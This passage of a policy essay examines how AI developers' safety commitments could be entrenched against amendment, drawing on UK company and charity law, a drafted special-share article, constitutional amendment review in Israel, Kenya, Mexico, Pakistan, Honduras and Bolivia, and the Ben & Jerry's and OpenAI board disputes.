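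- a change that would let its directors or members benefit from its property

Without that consent, the amendment is ineffective. If the members of a cancer research charity voted unanimously to run a donkey sanctuary instead, the old purpose would still bind the charity, even if it had filed the new text. Directors who spent its money on the sanctuary would be breaching their duties.

Since 2024, when a charitable company proposes new purposes, the Commission has had to consider the charity's original purposes, how close the new ones are to them, and whether the new ones suit present conditions. A safety reviewer could ask almost the same questions about a proposed change to an AI safety commitment. The law also limits what a company can gain by giving up its charitable status, because property it received as gifts must still serve charitable purposes.

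Community interest companies, a British form for social enterprises, have an "asset lock" that limits transfers of their assets for anything other than the community's benefit. Members cannot vote to remove the lock, because articles that conflict with it have no effect. The company also needs its regulator's approval to change its objects (its stated purposes), and it can give up this status only by closing or by becoming a charity or another kind of regulated body.

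A leading AI developer could hardly adopt either form, because a charity cannot pay profits to investors and a community interest company can normally distribute only 35 percent of its profits as dividends. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that this is why it had difficulty curbing its mission-minded directors in 2025. Delaware and California still supervised it at the time. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

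Legislators can, however, attach a consent rule to an ordinary company. Under the *Scottish National Investment Bank Act 2020*, the bank may amend certain articles only by a special resolution whose draft the Scottish Parliament has approved. But a company's members can override an entrenched article if they all agree, so the Scottish government, as the bank's only shareholder, could have bypassed this rule alone. *The Scottish National Investment Bank Act 2020 (Consequential Provision) Order 2020* therefore removed that right for the protected articles. Without similar legislation, a British AI developer with a single owner could entrench a commitment and delete it the same day. Google DeepMind's London company, which the Alphabet group wholly owns, is in that position.

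### A drafted article

Suppose a British developer with many shareholders wants to protect its promise not to deploy a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. It gives the reviewer a special share and adopts this article, worded here only for illustration:

1. The Company shall not deploy a model that has reached a threshold in its Safety Framework until the safeguards listed for that threshold are in place.
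2. A revision that would allow the Company to deploy a model that the previous text would have held back has no effect until the Reviewer consents in writing.
3. Any amendment of this article, by vote at a meeting, written resolution, merger or any other means, is a variation of the rights of the Special Share and requires the Reviewer's written consent.
4. The Company shall not transfer a model that has reached a threshold, or license it for deployment by others, unless the recipient has first agreed with the Reviewer to be bound by this article.
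5. The Company shall give the Reviewer 60 days' notice of any step to which this article applies.
6. The Reviewer may not sell the Special Share. If the Reviewer ceases to exist, a named public official shall choose its successor, and no step that needs its consent may take effect until then.

The third paragraph mentions written resolutions to avoid a problem that arose in an earlier case. Maitland Chambers' *Maria Puzitskaya & Ors v St Paul's Mews (2017)* describes a company whose articles gave some members special voting rights at general meetings. The articles were written before the law allowed majority decisions in writing, and the court refused to extend the special rights to those decisions. The sixth paragraph borrows from the articles of Network Rail (2019), the company that owns most of Britain's railway tracks. Those articles make a government minister the "Special Member" and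 provide for a successor if a statute moves the minister's functions elsewhere.

### How the company could still escape

The other shareholders could not amend this article without the reviewer's consent, either by special resolution or by unanimous agreement, because the reviewer is also a shareholder. They would therefore put pressure on the reviewer, and whoever appoints or pays the reviewer would control the article indirectly. If the reviewer held no share, the shareholders could remove the article by unanimous agreement.

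A court could still change the commitment. Shareholders who thought the reviewer was abusing its veto could complain that it was running the company's affairs in a way that unfairly harmed them, and a judge who agreed could alter the articles. This is a reasonable safeguard, much like the Dutch rule for foundations. But the judge would consider what was fair to the investors, and the public would not be represented in the case.

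The company could also leave the text unchanged and decide that a model had not reached the threshold, because the article protects only the wording, not how the model is measured. The reviewer could challenge a test result only if it had access to the tests, which the company would have to grant in a separate clause or contract.

A takeover could make the article irrelevant without removing it. The new parent could buy the ordinary shares without touching the special share, move the research staff to another subsidiary and train the next model there. The fourth paragraph covers existing models but not what employees know. Unilever similarly bypassed Ben & Jerry's independent board in 2022 by working through the Israeli licensee. Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble", because the board had harmed the investors and brought about the sales it wanted to stop. A parent could avoid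 this result by adopting the same article, but the reviewer could not force it to.

Selling the models is the most dangerous route because it may be impossible to reverse. The fourth paragraph forbids an unprotected sale, but British law lets a buyer who deals with a company in good faith rely on the directors' authority even if the articles limit it. Knowing about the limit is not enough to show bad faith. The reviewer, as a member, could ask a court to stop the sale, but only before the company was legally obliged to complete it, which is why the 60 days' notice is needed. If directors sold without giving notice, the company could sue them for the loss, but the buyer would probably keep the models. If the developer became insolvent, its administrator would have a duty to its creditors and a strong reason to sell the models to the highest bidder.

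Delaware corporations can move to another jurisdiction most easily. Since 2022, they have needed only a majority of their voting stock, instead of unanimity, to convert into a company of another state, whose law may not recognise the reviewer's rights. A merger can also defeat those rights. In *Warner Communications v Chris-Craft* (1989), a class of stockholders could veto harmful changes to its rights, but the veto did not apply when the company made the change through a merger. In *Elliott v Avatex* (1998), another class kept its veto because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A Delaware version of the article would need those words and should also mention conversion.

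No provision in a company's articles of association can stop its staff from leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have guarded their missions against shareholders when the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI in 2023 did not require any change to the company's constitution. If most of a developer's researchers wanted a model released, they could threaten to join a rival with no such provision, and the reviewer would have to decide whether to consent.

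## What happens when a ruling against an amendment is resisted?

Alexander Hamilton thought courts were the weakest branch of government because they control neither the army nor the budget. Judges rely on other people to carry out their rulings, often the same officials who lost the case. A company reviewer would be weaker still, since the company would employ nearly everyone who had to obey the reviewer's rulings. The best recent evidence on resistance comes from Israel and Kenya, where judges stopped amendments that their governments badly wanted while those governments were holding up judicial appointments.

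### Israel's reasonableness amendment

Israel has no single written constitution. The Knesset, its 120-seat parliament, passes Basic Laws that have constitutional status. It can amend most of them by a simple majority, so a governing coalition can change them about as easily as ordinary laws. Since 1995 the Supreme Court has voided ordinary laws that conflict with Basic Laws, but until 2024 it had never voided part of a Basic Law.

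In January 2023 Yariv Levin, justice minister in Benjamin Netanyahu's new government, announced a plan to curb the Court. Two weeks later the Court barred a party leader with criminal convictions from serving as a minister, partly because it found the appointment extremely unreasonable. In July the Knesset abolished that ground of review by 64 votes to 0, after the opposition walked out. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, the amendment stopped every court from judging the reasonableness of any decision by the cabinet or a minister, including appointments and refusals to act. Critics mainly feared that the government would dismiss the attorney general.

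Hundreds of thousands of Israelis protested, and thousands of military reservists said they would stop volunteering. Netanyahu declined to say whether he would obey a ruling against the amendment.

For the first time, all 15 justices heard a case together. On January 1, 2024, 12 of them held that the Court may review Basic Laws and intervene in extreme cases, according to Versa's translation of the official abstract of *Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset*. Only eight of the 12 thought this amendment was extreme enough to void. Those eight were also about to lose their majority, because two of them had retired in October and could sign judgments for only three months afterward.

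The government did not defy the ruling. Israel was at war in Gaza, and Levin complained about the timing and promised to carry on with his plans. The ruling also gave ministers no order to disobey, since it only let judges keep hearing claims that a decision was unreasonable.

### Resistance through appointments

Levin had more power over who sat on the Court. He chaired the nine-member committee that selects judges, and after the chief justice retired in October 2023 he refused to hold a vote on a successor. By custom the post goes to the longest-serving justice, and the next in line was Isaac Amit, a liberal. The Jerusalem Post's *Seventy-nine judicial appointees to be sworn in after lengthy selection freeze* reports that the Court eventually ordered Levin to hold the vote. The committee chose Amit in January 2025, and the whole cabinet boycotted his swearing-in.

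In March 2025 the Knesset passed an amendment that replaced the bar association's two representatives on the committee with lawyers chosen by politicians and gave elected officials the decisive say over Supreme Court appointments. The change was due to take effect with the next Knesset. Meanwhile Levin stopped convening the committee, arguing that appointments without broad agreement would deepen the country's divisions.

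On May 31, 2026, after almost a year and a half, the Court unanimously ordered Levin to take the steps needed to fill the vacancies in the district courts. Levin called the ruling unlawful but partly complied. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reported that he announced meetings to choose traffic, family and juvenile judges rather than the district judges the Court had asked for. The committee selected 79 judges and registrars, only six of them for district courts, though it also temporarily moved 15 serving judges there.

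A week after the May ruling, the Court ordered Levin to cooperate with Amit on appointments that need both their signatures, and to pay 30,000 shekels in costs. According to Ynet, the judges wrote that someone who works to block an action cannot then benefit from the fact that it did not happen. Levin continued to deny that Amit was lawfully president. He told Kikar HaShabbat (2026) that the judges had appointed themselves and were now publishing the appointment themselves.

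Levin may not have needed to win the argument, because the Supreme Court had only 11 of its 15 justices by September 2026. A new justice needs seven of the committee's nine votes, so the Court did not order Levin to fill the seats. NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli site, reported in August that Levin had told associates that reform would become unnecessary because the judges would disappear by themselves. The standoff also delayed cases. By November, some people were waiting up to two years for a hearing, and courts were hearing criminal appeals when the sentence was almost over, according to Ynet.

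### The election of October 2026

The overhaul was again central to the 2026 campaign. *Israel election 2026* (Ettinger, Halabi and colleagues, 2026) found the parties divided over judicial appointments and the Court's powers. On October 27 Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats and its opponents won 67, including 19 for Arab parties. The new majority replaced the speaker and began repealing the overhaul before anyone had formed a government (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*).

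The bill to restore the old judicial selection committee passed its first reading by 60 votes to 4 on November 30 and must pass two more readings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*. On December 6, Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, told the president that he had formed a government. Lubell and Scheer (2026) expected a confidence vote within days, in *Israel's Eisenkot announces new government, set to unseat Netanyahu*.

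The Court heard petitions against the 2025 amendment in June, and the Knesset may well repeal it before the judges need to rule. Repeal would spare them another confrontation, but a later coalition could pass the amendment again with a simple majority.

### Kenya's Building Bridges bill

Under Kenya's 2010 constitution, citizens can propose an amendment by "popular initiative", which needs a million signatures and the approval of most of the 47 county assemblies before it goes to Parliament. If the amendment affects any of ten listed matters, such as the bill of rights or the president's term, it also needs a referendum.

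In 2018 President Uhuru Kenyatta and his main rival, Raila Odinga, made peace after a disputed election and launched the Building Bridges Initiative. Its bill would have created the post of prime minister and added 70 parliamentary constituencies. Supporters collected the required signatures, more than 40 county assemblies approved the bill, and both houses of Parliament had passed it by May 11, 2021.

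Two days later, five High Court judges stopped it. They adopted the basic structure doctrine and held that only the people could change that structure, through civic education, public debate, a constituent assembly and a referendum, in that order. They also held that the popular initiative is reserved for citizens and not open to a president. The Court of Appeal upheld most of this in August.

The Supreme Court gave the final judgment on March 31, 2022, and rejected the basic structure doctrine by six votes to one. Chief Justice Martha Koome reasoned that the constitution already protects its fundamentals by requiring public participation and a referendum, so judges had no need to add another barrier. But a majority also held that a president cannot start a popular initiative and that Kenyatta had started this one, which was enough to block the bill.

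The narrower ruling was easier to accept because it set out how future governments could lawfully amend the constitution and left every part of it open to amendment. It still blocked the bill as firmly as the High Court's ruling had. The referendum, which the electoral commission would have had to organise, did not go ahead. Kenyatta had fought the case by appealing, and when he lost he had only five months left in office. William Ruto, his deputy, who had opposed the bill, won the next election.

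Kenyatta resisted the courts on appointments. In 2019 the Judicial Service Commission sent him the names of 41 new judges, whom the constitution required him to appoint. He refused, alleging integrity problems that he never substantiated in public. The High Court ruled in February 2020 that he had to appoint them, but he did nothing for more than a year. In June 2021, three weeks after the High Court stopped his bill, he appointed 34 and left out six. Two of the six, Joel Ngugi and George Odunga, were among the judges who had ruled against him. The refusal began long before that ruling, so it was not simply revenge, but every other judge in Kenya could see who had been left out. Ruto appointed all six within a day or so of taking office in September 2022.

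### Mexico and Pakistan remove the reviewer

A government with a large enough majority can change its judges' powers instead of defying their rulings. In September 2024 Mexico amended its constitution so that voters would elect all judges. Several judges ordered the government to halt the change, and one ordered President Claudia Sheinbaum to remove the amendment from the official gazette. Sheinbaum refused, saying that a judge had no authority to block an amendment. On October 31 Congress and the states amended the constitution again to bar legal challenges to any amendment, including challenges already before the courts. India's Parliament had tried to impose a similar bar in 1976.

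India's judges voided their version, and Mexico's Supreme Court came close to striking down much of the plan for electing judges. Five days after the second amendment, seven of its eleven justices supported a proposal to do so, one short of the eight needed. Most of the justices had already announced that they would leave rather than stand for election. Elected judges took over in September 2025, after an election in which about 13 percent of the electorate voted.

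Since the 1980s, Pakistan's constitution has barred courts from questioning amendments, although a majority of the Supreme Court claimed in 2015 that it could still do so in some cases. In October 2024 Parliament passed an amendment that gave it control over choosing the chief justice. Lawyers challenged the amendment, and their case was still pending in November 2025, when Parliament passed another that moved constitutional cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The government chose the new court's first chief justice. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. The new court would now hear the challenge to the 2024 amendment, although its judges held their posts because of the 2025 amendment.

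Israel's government needed only a simple majority to do the same. Levin's original plan included a clause letting the Knesset override the Court, but Netanyahu dropped it after months of protests. The size of the majority therefore does not explain the difference. Sheinbaum had just won a landslide with judicial elections in her party's program, and the army backed Pakistan's government. In Israel, a large and well-organised part of the public was defending the Court.

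### Ben & Jerry's: losing slowly

The independent directors on Ben & Jerry's board choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter explain that the terms of the 2000 sale let these directors override Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", and gave Unilever control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years.

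The arrangement failed over the 2021 decision to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, which the board and its chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced against Unilever's objections. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though Fried and Reiter do not show how much of the loss the dispute caused. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. When Unilever handed the Israeli business to its licensee in 2022, the directors sued. A federal judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, and the two sides settled that December.

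In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and silencing statements about Gaza. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed most of that suit in August 2026 but let claims about payments and governance continue. This fits the view that courts enforce specific terms more readily than a general promise to respect a mission.

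In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Soon afterwards, new rules that included a nine-year limit on directors' terms ended Mittal's time as chair of the Ben & Jerry's board. Magnum later accused her of abusive conduct and of creating a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). The charitable foundation linked to the brand complained that its funding had stopped, while Magnum said it was committed to paying (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Three new independent directors joined in August 2026 (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026). The board still exists, and some of its legal rights may survive, but its parent has had five years to change its members and the company around it.

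### OpenAI: losing in five days

OpenAI's board had far more formal power than Ben & Jerry's. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the whole business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On November 17 four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and nobody seriously disputed their right to do so.

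Microsoft and the employees OpenAI depended on sided with Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. Many of the employees who threatened to leave were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. Fried and Reiter add that the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety later left OpenAI to found possible competitors.

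The OpenAI board lost partly because of the financial stakes of staff and suppliers, but it also weakened its own position. It gave the public and employees almost no reasons, and it removed a popular leader, which is more disruptive than restoring an earlier version of a policy. A law firm later found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had driven the decision. Staff who would strike over the loss of their chief executive might still accept a two-month delay to a model, particularly if the reviewer had published its reasons.

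### Who has to act?

Decisions were most secure when the losing side could do nothing useful about them. The table sets out whose action each decision needed.

| Decision | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2024: reasonableness amendment void | Judges keep applying the old standard | Held |
| Kenya, 2022: Building Bridges bill void | Electoral commission holds no referendum | Held |
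| Kenya, 2020: appoint the 41 judges | The president signs | Ignored, then obeyed in part |
| Israel, 2026: fill district court vacancies | The justice minister convenes a committee | Obeyed in part |
| Mexico, 2024: withdraw the judicial amendment | The president changes the gazette | Ignored |
| OpenAI, 2023: new chief executive | Staff and Microsoft stay | Reversed |

Colombia in 2010 also fits the pattern, since blocking Uribe's third term only required officials not to hold a referendum. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, and the politics differed in each. Still, it's easier to resist an order to act than an order that preserves the status quo, because officials who delay acting get what they want in the meantime.

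Voiding a revision leaves the old text in place, which would seem to put the reviewer on the right side of this line, but the company's own staff apply that text. In Israel, independent judges kept using the reasonableness standard whatever the ministers thought. In a company, the executives who lost the ruling could release the model anyway, without needing an outside body such as an electoral commission to organise the release.

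### What a safety reviewer could have

The company could give the reviewer something like that commission by making a release depend on outsiders. Its contracts with the cloud companies that host its models could require a certificate from the reviewer before a new model goes live. A government customer or an insurer could demand the same. Executives who wanted to ignore a ruling would then need other organisations to break their own rules. Cloud companies are the weakest choice, since some of them hold large stakes in the developers, and Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave credible. A government customer has less to gain from a release, but it may want the model badly enough to waive the certificate.

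The reviewer would need the support of the company's employees, whom constitutional courts don't have to win over in quite the same way. It could let staff nominate one of its members, publish its reasons and, as Kenya's Supreme Court did, rule on narrow grounds when those are enough. These steps would not remove the employees' financial interest in a release, but they might be enough to divide them, and a chief executive backed by only half of the research staff would be in a much weaker position than Altman was.

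Open defiance should also carry serious risks. Israel's ministers risked strikes, protests and a crisis with the army. A listed company that tells investors that a reviewer's rulings bind it, and then ignores one, risks lawsuits from shareholders who relied on the statement. The company could also deposit a fixed penalty with a bank, to be paid out if an arbitrator finds that it released a model in breach of a ruling. The penalty would have to be very large, because a company that expected a new model to earn billions would treat a $50 million fine as an ordinary cost.

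Slow obstruction is a more likely danger than open defiance, since Levin, Kenyatta and Unilever all did better by delaying and replacing people than by refusing to obey. A vacancy on Israel's Supreme Court weakened the Court without hurting Levin, which is a good reason to freeze revisions that weaken the commitments while a reviewer's seat is empty. The reviewer's parent organization or funder should also be unable to impose new term limits or conduct rules on sitting members.

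Delay helps a company more than it helps a government. Kenya's six judges waited three years and Israel's district courts a year and a half, and in both countries an election then brought in people who wanted to repair the damage. The public cannot vote out a company's directors, and a developer can release several generations of models in a year and a half. An emergency arbitrator who can rule within days, and whose order a court will enforce, would therefore be more useful to a reviewer than a strong case that takes two years to win.

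## How can review of amendments itself do harm?

Final rulings, secure tenure for members and a veto that shareholders cannot remove would make a reviewer stronger, but also make its mistakes harder to undo. A company that gained control of such a reviewer could use it to get rid of the rules the reviewer exists to protect. Even an honest reviewer may enforce a rule that has turned out to be wrong. A company may also promise less in the first place if it expects its rules to be permanent.

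### Honduras: the clause that nobody could amend

Honduras's 1982 constitution barred anyone who had served as president from holding the office again. Article 374 made that ban unamendable, and under Article 239 anyone who proposed changing it would immediately lose any public office they held and be barred from office for ten years.

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras tried to hold a non-binding vote on calling a constituent assembly. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power, though he never admitted this. Soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress declared that he had forfeited his office under Article 239. Landau (2015) notes in *Honduras* that Congress had no power to impeach a president.

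Six years later, many of the same politicians found the clause inconvenient. In late 2012 Congress had illegally replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber after they voted against a law on the police. Fifteen deputies from the governing National Party and a former president then asked the chamber to set the ban aside, and in April 2015 it did so unanimously. Marsteintredet (2015), in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*, sets out the reasoning:

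- Punishing people for promoting re-election violated their freedom of speech.
- The ban itself violated the rights of voters and candidates under human rights treaties.
- The ban had once been a reasonable restriction, but Honduran democracy was now stable enough to do without it.

The chamber also set aside the part of Article 374 that protected the ban, since there was no longer anything for it to protect.

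The first argument is reasonable, but it justifies removing only the penalties. *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* (Landau and Sheppard, 2015) makes this point and the more basic one that the usual argument from delegated power protects a country's original constitution, which in Honduras included the term limit. One judge reportedly tried to withdraw his vote the next day, which would have sent the case to the full Supreme Court, but his colleagues did not let him.

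President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. The text of Article 239 still bans presidential re-election, but the courts do not apply it.

### Bolivia: a human right to run again

Bolivia's 2009 constitution allows a president one consecutive re-election. In February 2016 voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run for a fourth term. His allies then argued before the Constitutional Tribunal that the limit clashed with international human rights law, and in November 2017 the judges agreed. According to *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020), four of the seven judges elected to the tribunal in 2011 had previously worked in Morales's administration.

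The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2021) rejected the premise of both rulings in an advisory opinion that Colombia had requested. It concluded that no human rights treaty, declaration or custom creates a right to unlimited re-election, and that states may prohibit it. The opinion did not consider a single-term limit like the one in Honduras, but the Honduran chamber had left the country with no limit at all.

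Bolivia's tribunal reversed its 2017 ruling in December 2023, when two of its judges held that nobody may serve more than two terms, consecutive or not (El País, *El Tribunal Constitucional establece que la reelección indefinida no existe*, 2023). Eight judges confirmed this in May 2025, relying partly on the 2016 referendum and the Inter-American opinion (Correo del Sur, 2025).

This was a better result, but the judges who reached it had problems of their own. Their terms were due to expire in December 2023, and *Control político sobre el control constitucional en Bolivia* (Montenegro Caballero, 2024) recounts that they struck down parts of a bill that would have arranged an interim handover. They then stayed in office. The wider limit also required some interpretation, because the constitution's wording restricts only consecutive re-election. That limit kept out Morales, by then a rival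 of the sitting president. In 2024 a senator allied with Morales told reporters that she would defy a tribunal that was "not independent", according to JURIST's *Bolivia court bars discontinuous presidential terms to end Morales’ election bid* (2024).

The 2015 ruling still stands in Honduras. In July 2026, when Hernández was about to return home after a US pardon for drug trafficking, Mejía Rivera (2026) argued in *La ilegitimidad de la reelección presidencial* that the ruling usurped the people's authority and was legally invalid. Quintero (2026) reports in *CSJ garantiza juez independiente en el caso de Juan Orlando Hernández* that the president of the Supreme Court called the matter closed. Mendoza (2026) warns in *La herencia de JOH* that any politician could now use the same route.

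### Abusive review, in a state and in a company

Landau and Dixon define abusive judicial review as judges intentionally undermining the minimum core of electoral democracy. In the weak form, a court upholds antidemocratic action by the government. In the strong form, the court undermines democracy itself, as Bolivia's did when it removed presidential term limits after voters had refused to loosen them. Landau and Dixon consider the Honduran case somewhat less clearly abusive, because the effect on the country's democracy was less certain.

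Requiring intent separates these cases from honest mistakes, but the requirement is hard to apply. Tushnet (2021), in *Review of Dixon & Landau*, objects that nobody can tell from a proposed change alone whether its author is acting in bad faith. He would look instead at what the government wants to do once the change passes. A ruling that goes much further than its reasons require, as the Honduran ruling did, is a practical warning sign.

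A company's reviewer could fail in either way. In the weak form, the board loosens its safety framework and a friendly reviewer certifies that the new text is still faithful to the framework's purpose. In the strong form, the reviewer nullifies a commitment without the board revising anything. For example, the reviewer could adopt Anthropic's 2026 argument against pausing unilaterally and rule that a duty to halt training conflicts with the purpose of reducing catastrophic risk. The duty would stay in the published text, as the term limit did in Honduras, and no changelog would show that it no longer applied.

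The company would then be worse to deal with than one that had no reviewer, because employees, customers and legislators would rely on the certificate. Landau and Dixon think captured courts are most useful to a government when the public still considers them independent. In Senegal and Ecuador, where few people trusted the judges, rulings in favour of presidents who wanted to stay in office met strong resistance. A reviewer that had ruled honestly for several years would therefore be the most valuable one to capture.

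The simplest protection is to let the reviewer block revisions that weaken the core, but not suspend, reinterpret or remove commitments that the company has left alone. If the company captured such a reviewer, the veto would stop working and outsiders would be falsely reassured, but the reviewer could not weaken the commitments on the company's behalf. Someone else has to enforce this limit, however. Honduran law allowed challenges to statutes, treaties and constitutional reforms and did not mention the original constitution, but the chamber reviewed the original constitution anyway. The company's agreement with the reviewer could let an employee or customer ask an arbitrator to set aside a ruling that exceeds the reviewer's powers.

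Landau and Dixon's other remedies concern appointments. In Colombia, the president and two high courts each nominate candidates for a third of the seats on the Constitutional Court, and the Senate chooses among them. Landau and Dixon also recommend staggered terms, so that few seats open at once. A company could split appointments to its review panel among, for example, its trustees, its employees and an outside scientific body, and send any case with a dissent to a larger panel. These measures mostly delay capture. In some fragile democracies, Landau and Dixon would consider a weaker court, since a strong one may become a "loaded weapon" for whoever captures it.

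### Locking in a mistake

The Honduran clause did harm before anyone captured the judges. Because nobody could lawfully propose changing the term limit, a proposal for a new constitution could look like a crime, and Zelaya's opponents used this as a pretext for removing him in 2009. The country's truth commission later criticised the unamendable clauses because they seemed to rule out replacing the constitution. Landau and Sheppard suggest that requiring larger majorities and limiting the timing of amendments might have protected the term limit while leaving a lawful way to change it.

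Silvia Suteu makes the broadest criticism of eternity clauses in *Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism* (2021). Scholars tend to treat the clauses as defences of democracy, largely because of Germany, but Suteu looks at a wider range of countries and finds that they can also protect a majority's identity at the expense of minorities, or preserve a bargain that rival elites struck to get a constitution adopted. She thinks the clauses are most attractive in fragile and post-conflict states, where they are also least effective and most open to abuse.

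Her criticism is more about what drafters choose to protect than about protection itself, but companies could easily make the same choices. A developer's core commitments might reflect whatever its commercial and safety teams could agree on in a particular year, or a condition its largest customer wanted, yet they would look like a considered judgment about catastrophic risk.

A rule adopted in good faith can also be mistaken. Suppose the core forbids the company to give outsiders access to a dangerous model until the safeguards are finished. If outside testers turned out to be the best at finding holes in safeguards, the rule would keep them away until they could no longer help much. The reviewer would still have to enforce it, because letting the testers in would plainly breach the text.

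A duty to stop is harder to assess, because the developer may never learn whether stopping was a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models carry a yearly risk of catastrophe of one in a thousand, and its careless rivals' models carry a combined risk of four in a thousand. If the careful developer stops, and its customers and researchers move to the rivals and raise their risk to six in a thousand, the total risk rises from five in a thousand to six. If the rivals' risk rises only to four and a half, the total falls. Nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to distinguish the two cases, and a fixed duty would require the developer to stop in both.

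Defenders of a fixed rule can fairly reply that a company able to drop the duty will usually convince itself that it faces the first case. This is a good reason to make the company prove that to someone else, but a weaker reason to deny it the chance.

Contiades and Fotiadou describe another harm, using the example of the financial crisis that began in 2008. The constitutions of Greece and Portugal gave prominence to social rights, but governments cut benefits when they ran short of money. The rights did little for the people who held them, and the cuts damaged confidence that the constitution was binding. Similarly, if an AI developer included a promise it couldn't keep among its core commitments and then broke it, outsiders would have reason to doubt the others.

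### Would companies promise less?

No AI developer has yet made a safety commitment that it could not change, so there is no direct evidence from the industry. Anthropic's experience is suggestive, though. It replaced its promise to hold back with softer goals, even though it had always been free to revise the promise. A company that expected the promise to be permanent would probably have been more cautious about making it.

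Company law is a clearer example. Victorian companies were not allowed to change their purposes, so they listed almost every purpose they could think of.

Treaty negotiators also soften their language when a promise will bind them. At the end of the Paris climate talks in 2015, the United States insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on developed countries' emissions targets, because a binding target might have needed Senate approval. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most of their treaties largely because they promise little beyond what they would have done anyway.

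The constitutional evidence is harder to interpret. Unamendable provisions have become common, so permanence does not seem to deter drafters. Many of the protected items are broad, but drafters may have chosen them because broad items are the ones worth protecting. Unlike a company, drafters also rarely bear the burden of their promises themselves.

A company that protects three commitments it means to keep tells the public more than one that publishes thirty and revises them every few months, so fewer promises would not always be a loss. Vague promises are a more serious problem, but the reviewer gives the company a reason to avoid them. The vaguer the core commitments, the more freedom the reviewer has to decide what they mean, so a company that fears an unpredictable ruling should prefer precise wording. It loses this incentive if it expects the reviewer to side with it.

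### Four safety valves

A drafter can include a lawful way out of a rule that proves wrong. The table compares four of them.

| Safety valve | Danger it reduces | Danger it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Lock-in, and reluctance to promise | The company can wait for the rule to lapse without having to persuade or capture anyone |
| Review at set intervals | Lock-in | Capture, because the company knows when friendly members would be most useful |
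| Replacement by a higher authority | Lock-in, and capture of the reviewer | Capture of the higher authority |
| Suspension with public reasons | Lock-in in an emergency, and reluctance to promise | Routine suspension, which leaves the rule empty |

Expiry dates can make a firm promise possible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years because several states would not give up nuclear weapons forever, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. But those states were also making promises to one another, whereas a developer with no counterparty could decline to renew an expensive duty. India's Parliament, by contrast, has kept extending the country's reserved legislative seats. For a safety framework, expiry dates suit exceptions better than duties, because the stricter rule returns when an exception expires.

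Regular reviews are useful for threshold definitions and test methods, which become outdated quickly. But if the whole core came up for review every three years, the company would have three years to prepare its case and influence appointments. Staggered terms would help, as would a rule that keeps the old text unless the review ends in agreement to change it.

Replacement by a higher authority is the least likely to gradually weaken a rule, because it requires an open decision by someone else. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows for such a replacement, and the Honduran crisis of 2009 shows what can happen when a constitution does not. For a company, the higher authority would be a legislature or the outside parties whose consent it needs to change its core commitments. They may be slow, and a government that wants a powerful model for its own use would be a poor guardian of a rule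 against building it.

Suspension is the quickest remedy and the easiest to abuse. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may suspend some rights in a war or similar emergency if it reports its measures and reasons, but it may never suspend the ban on torture. Canadian legislatures may override certain rights for renewable periods of up to five years. In 1982 Quebec's legislature, which objected to the new constitution, applied the override to all its existing laws.

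A developer could have a power closer to the European one. It could suspend a duty at once by publishing its reasons, and the suspension would end after, say, 60 days unless the reviewer agreed to extend it. The developer should not be able to suspend the rules on publication and review, since outsiders need them to judge the suspension. It also should not be able to suspend the rule on releasing a dangerous model's weights, because nobody could recall the weights after the 60 days.
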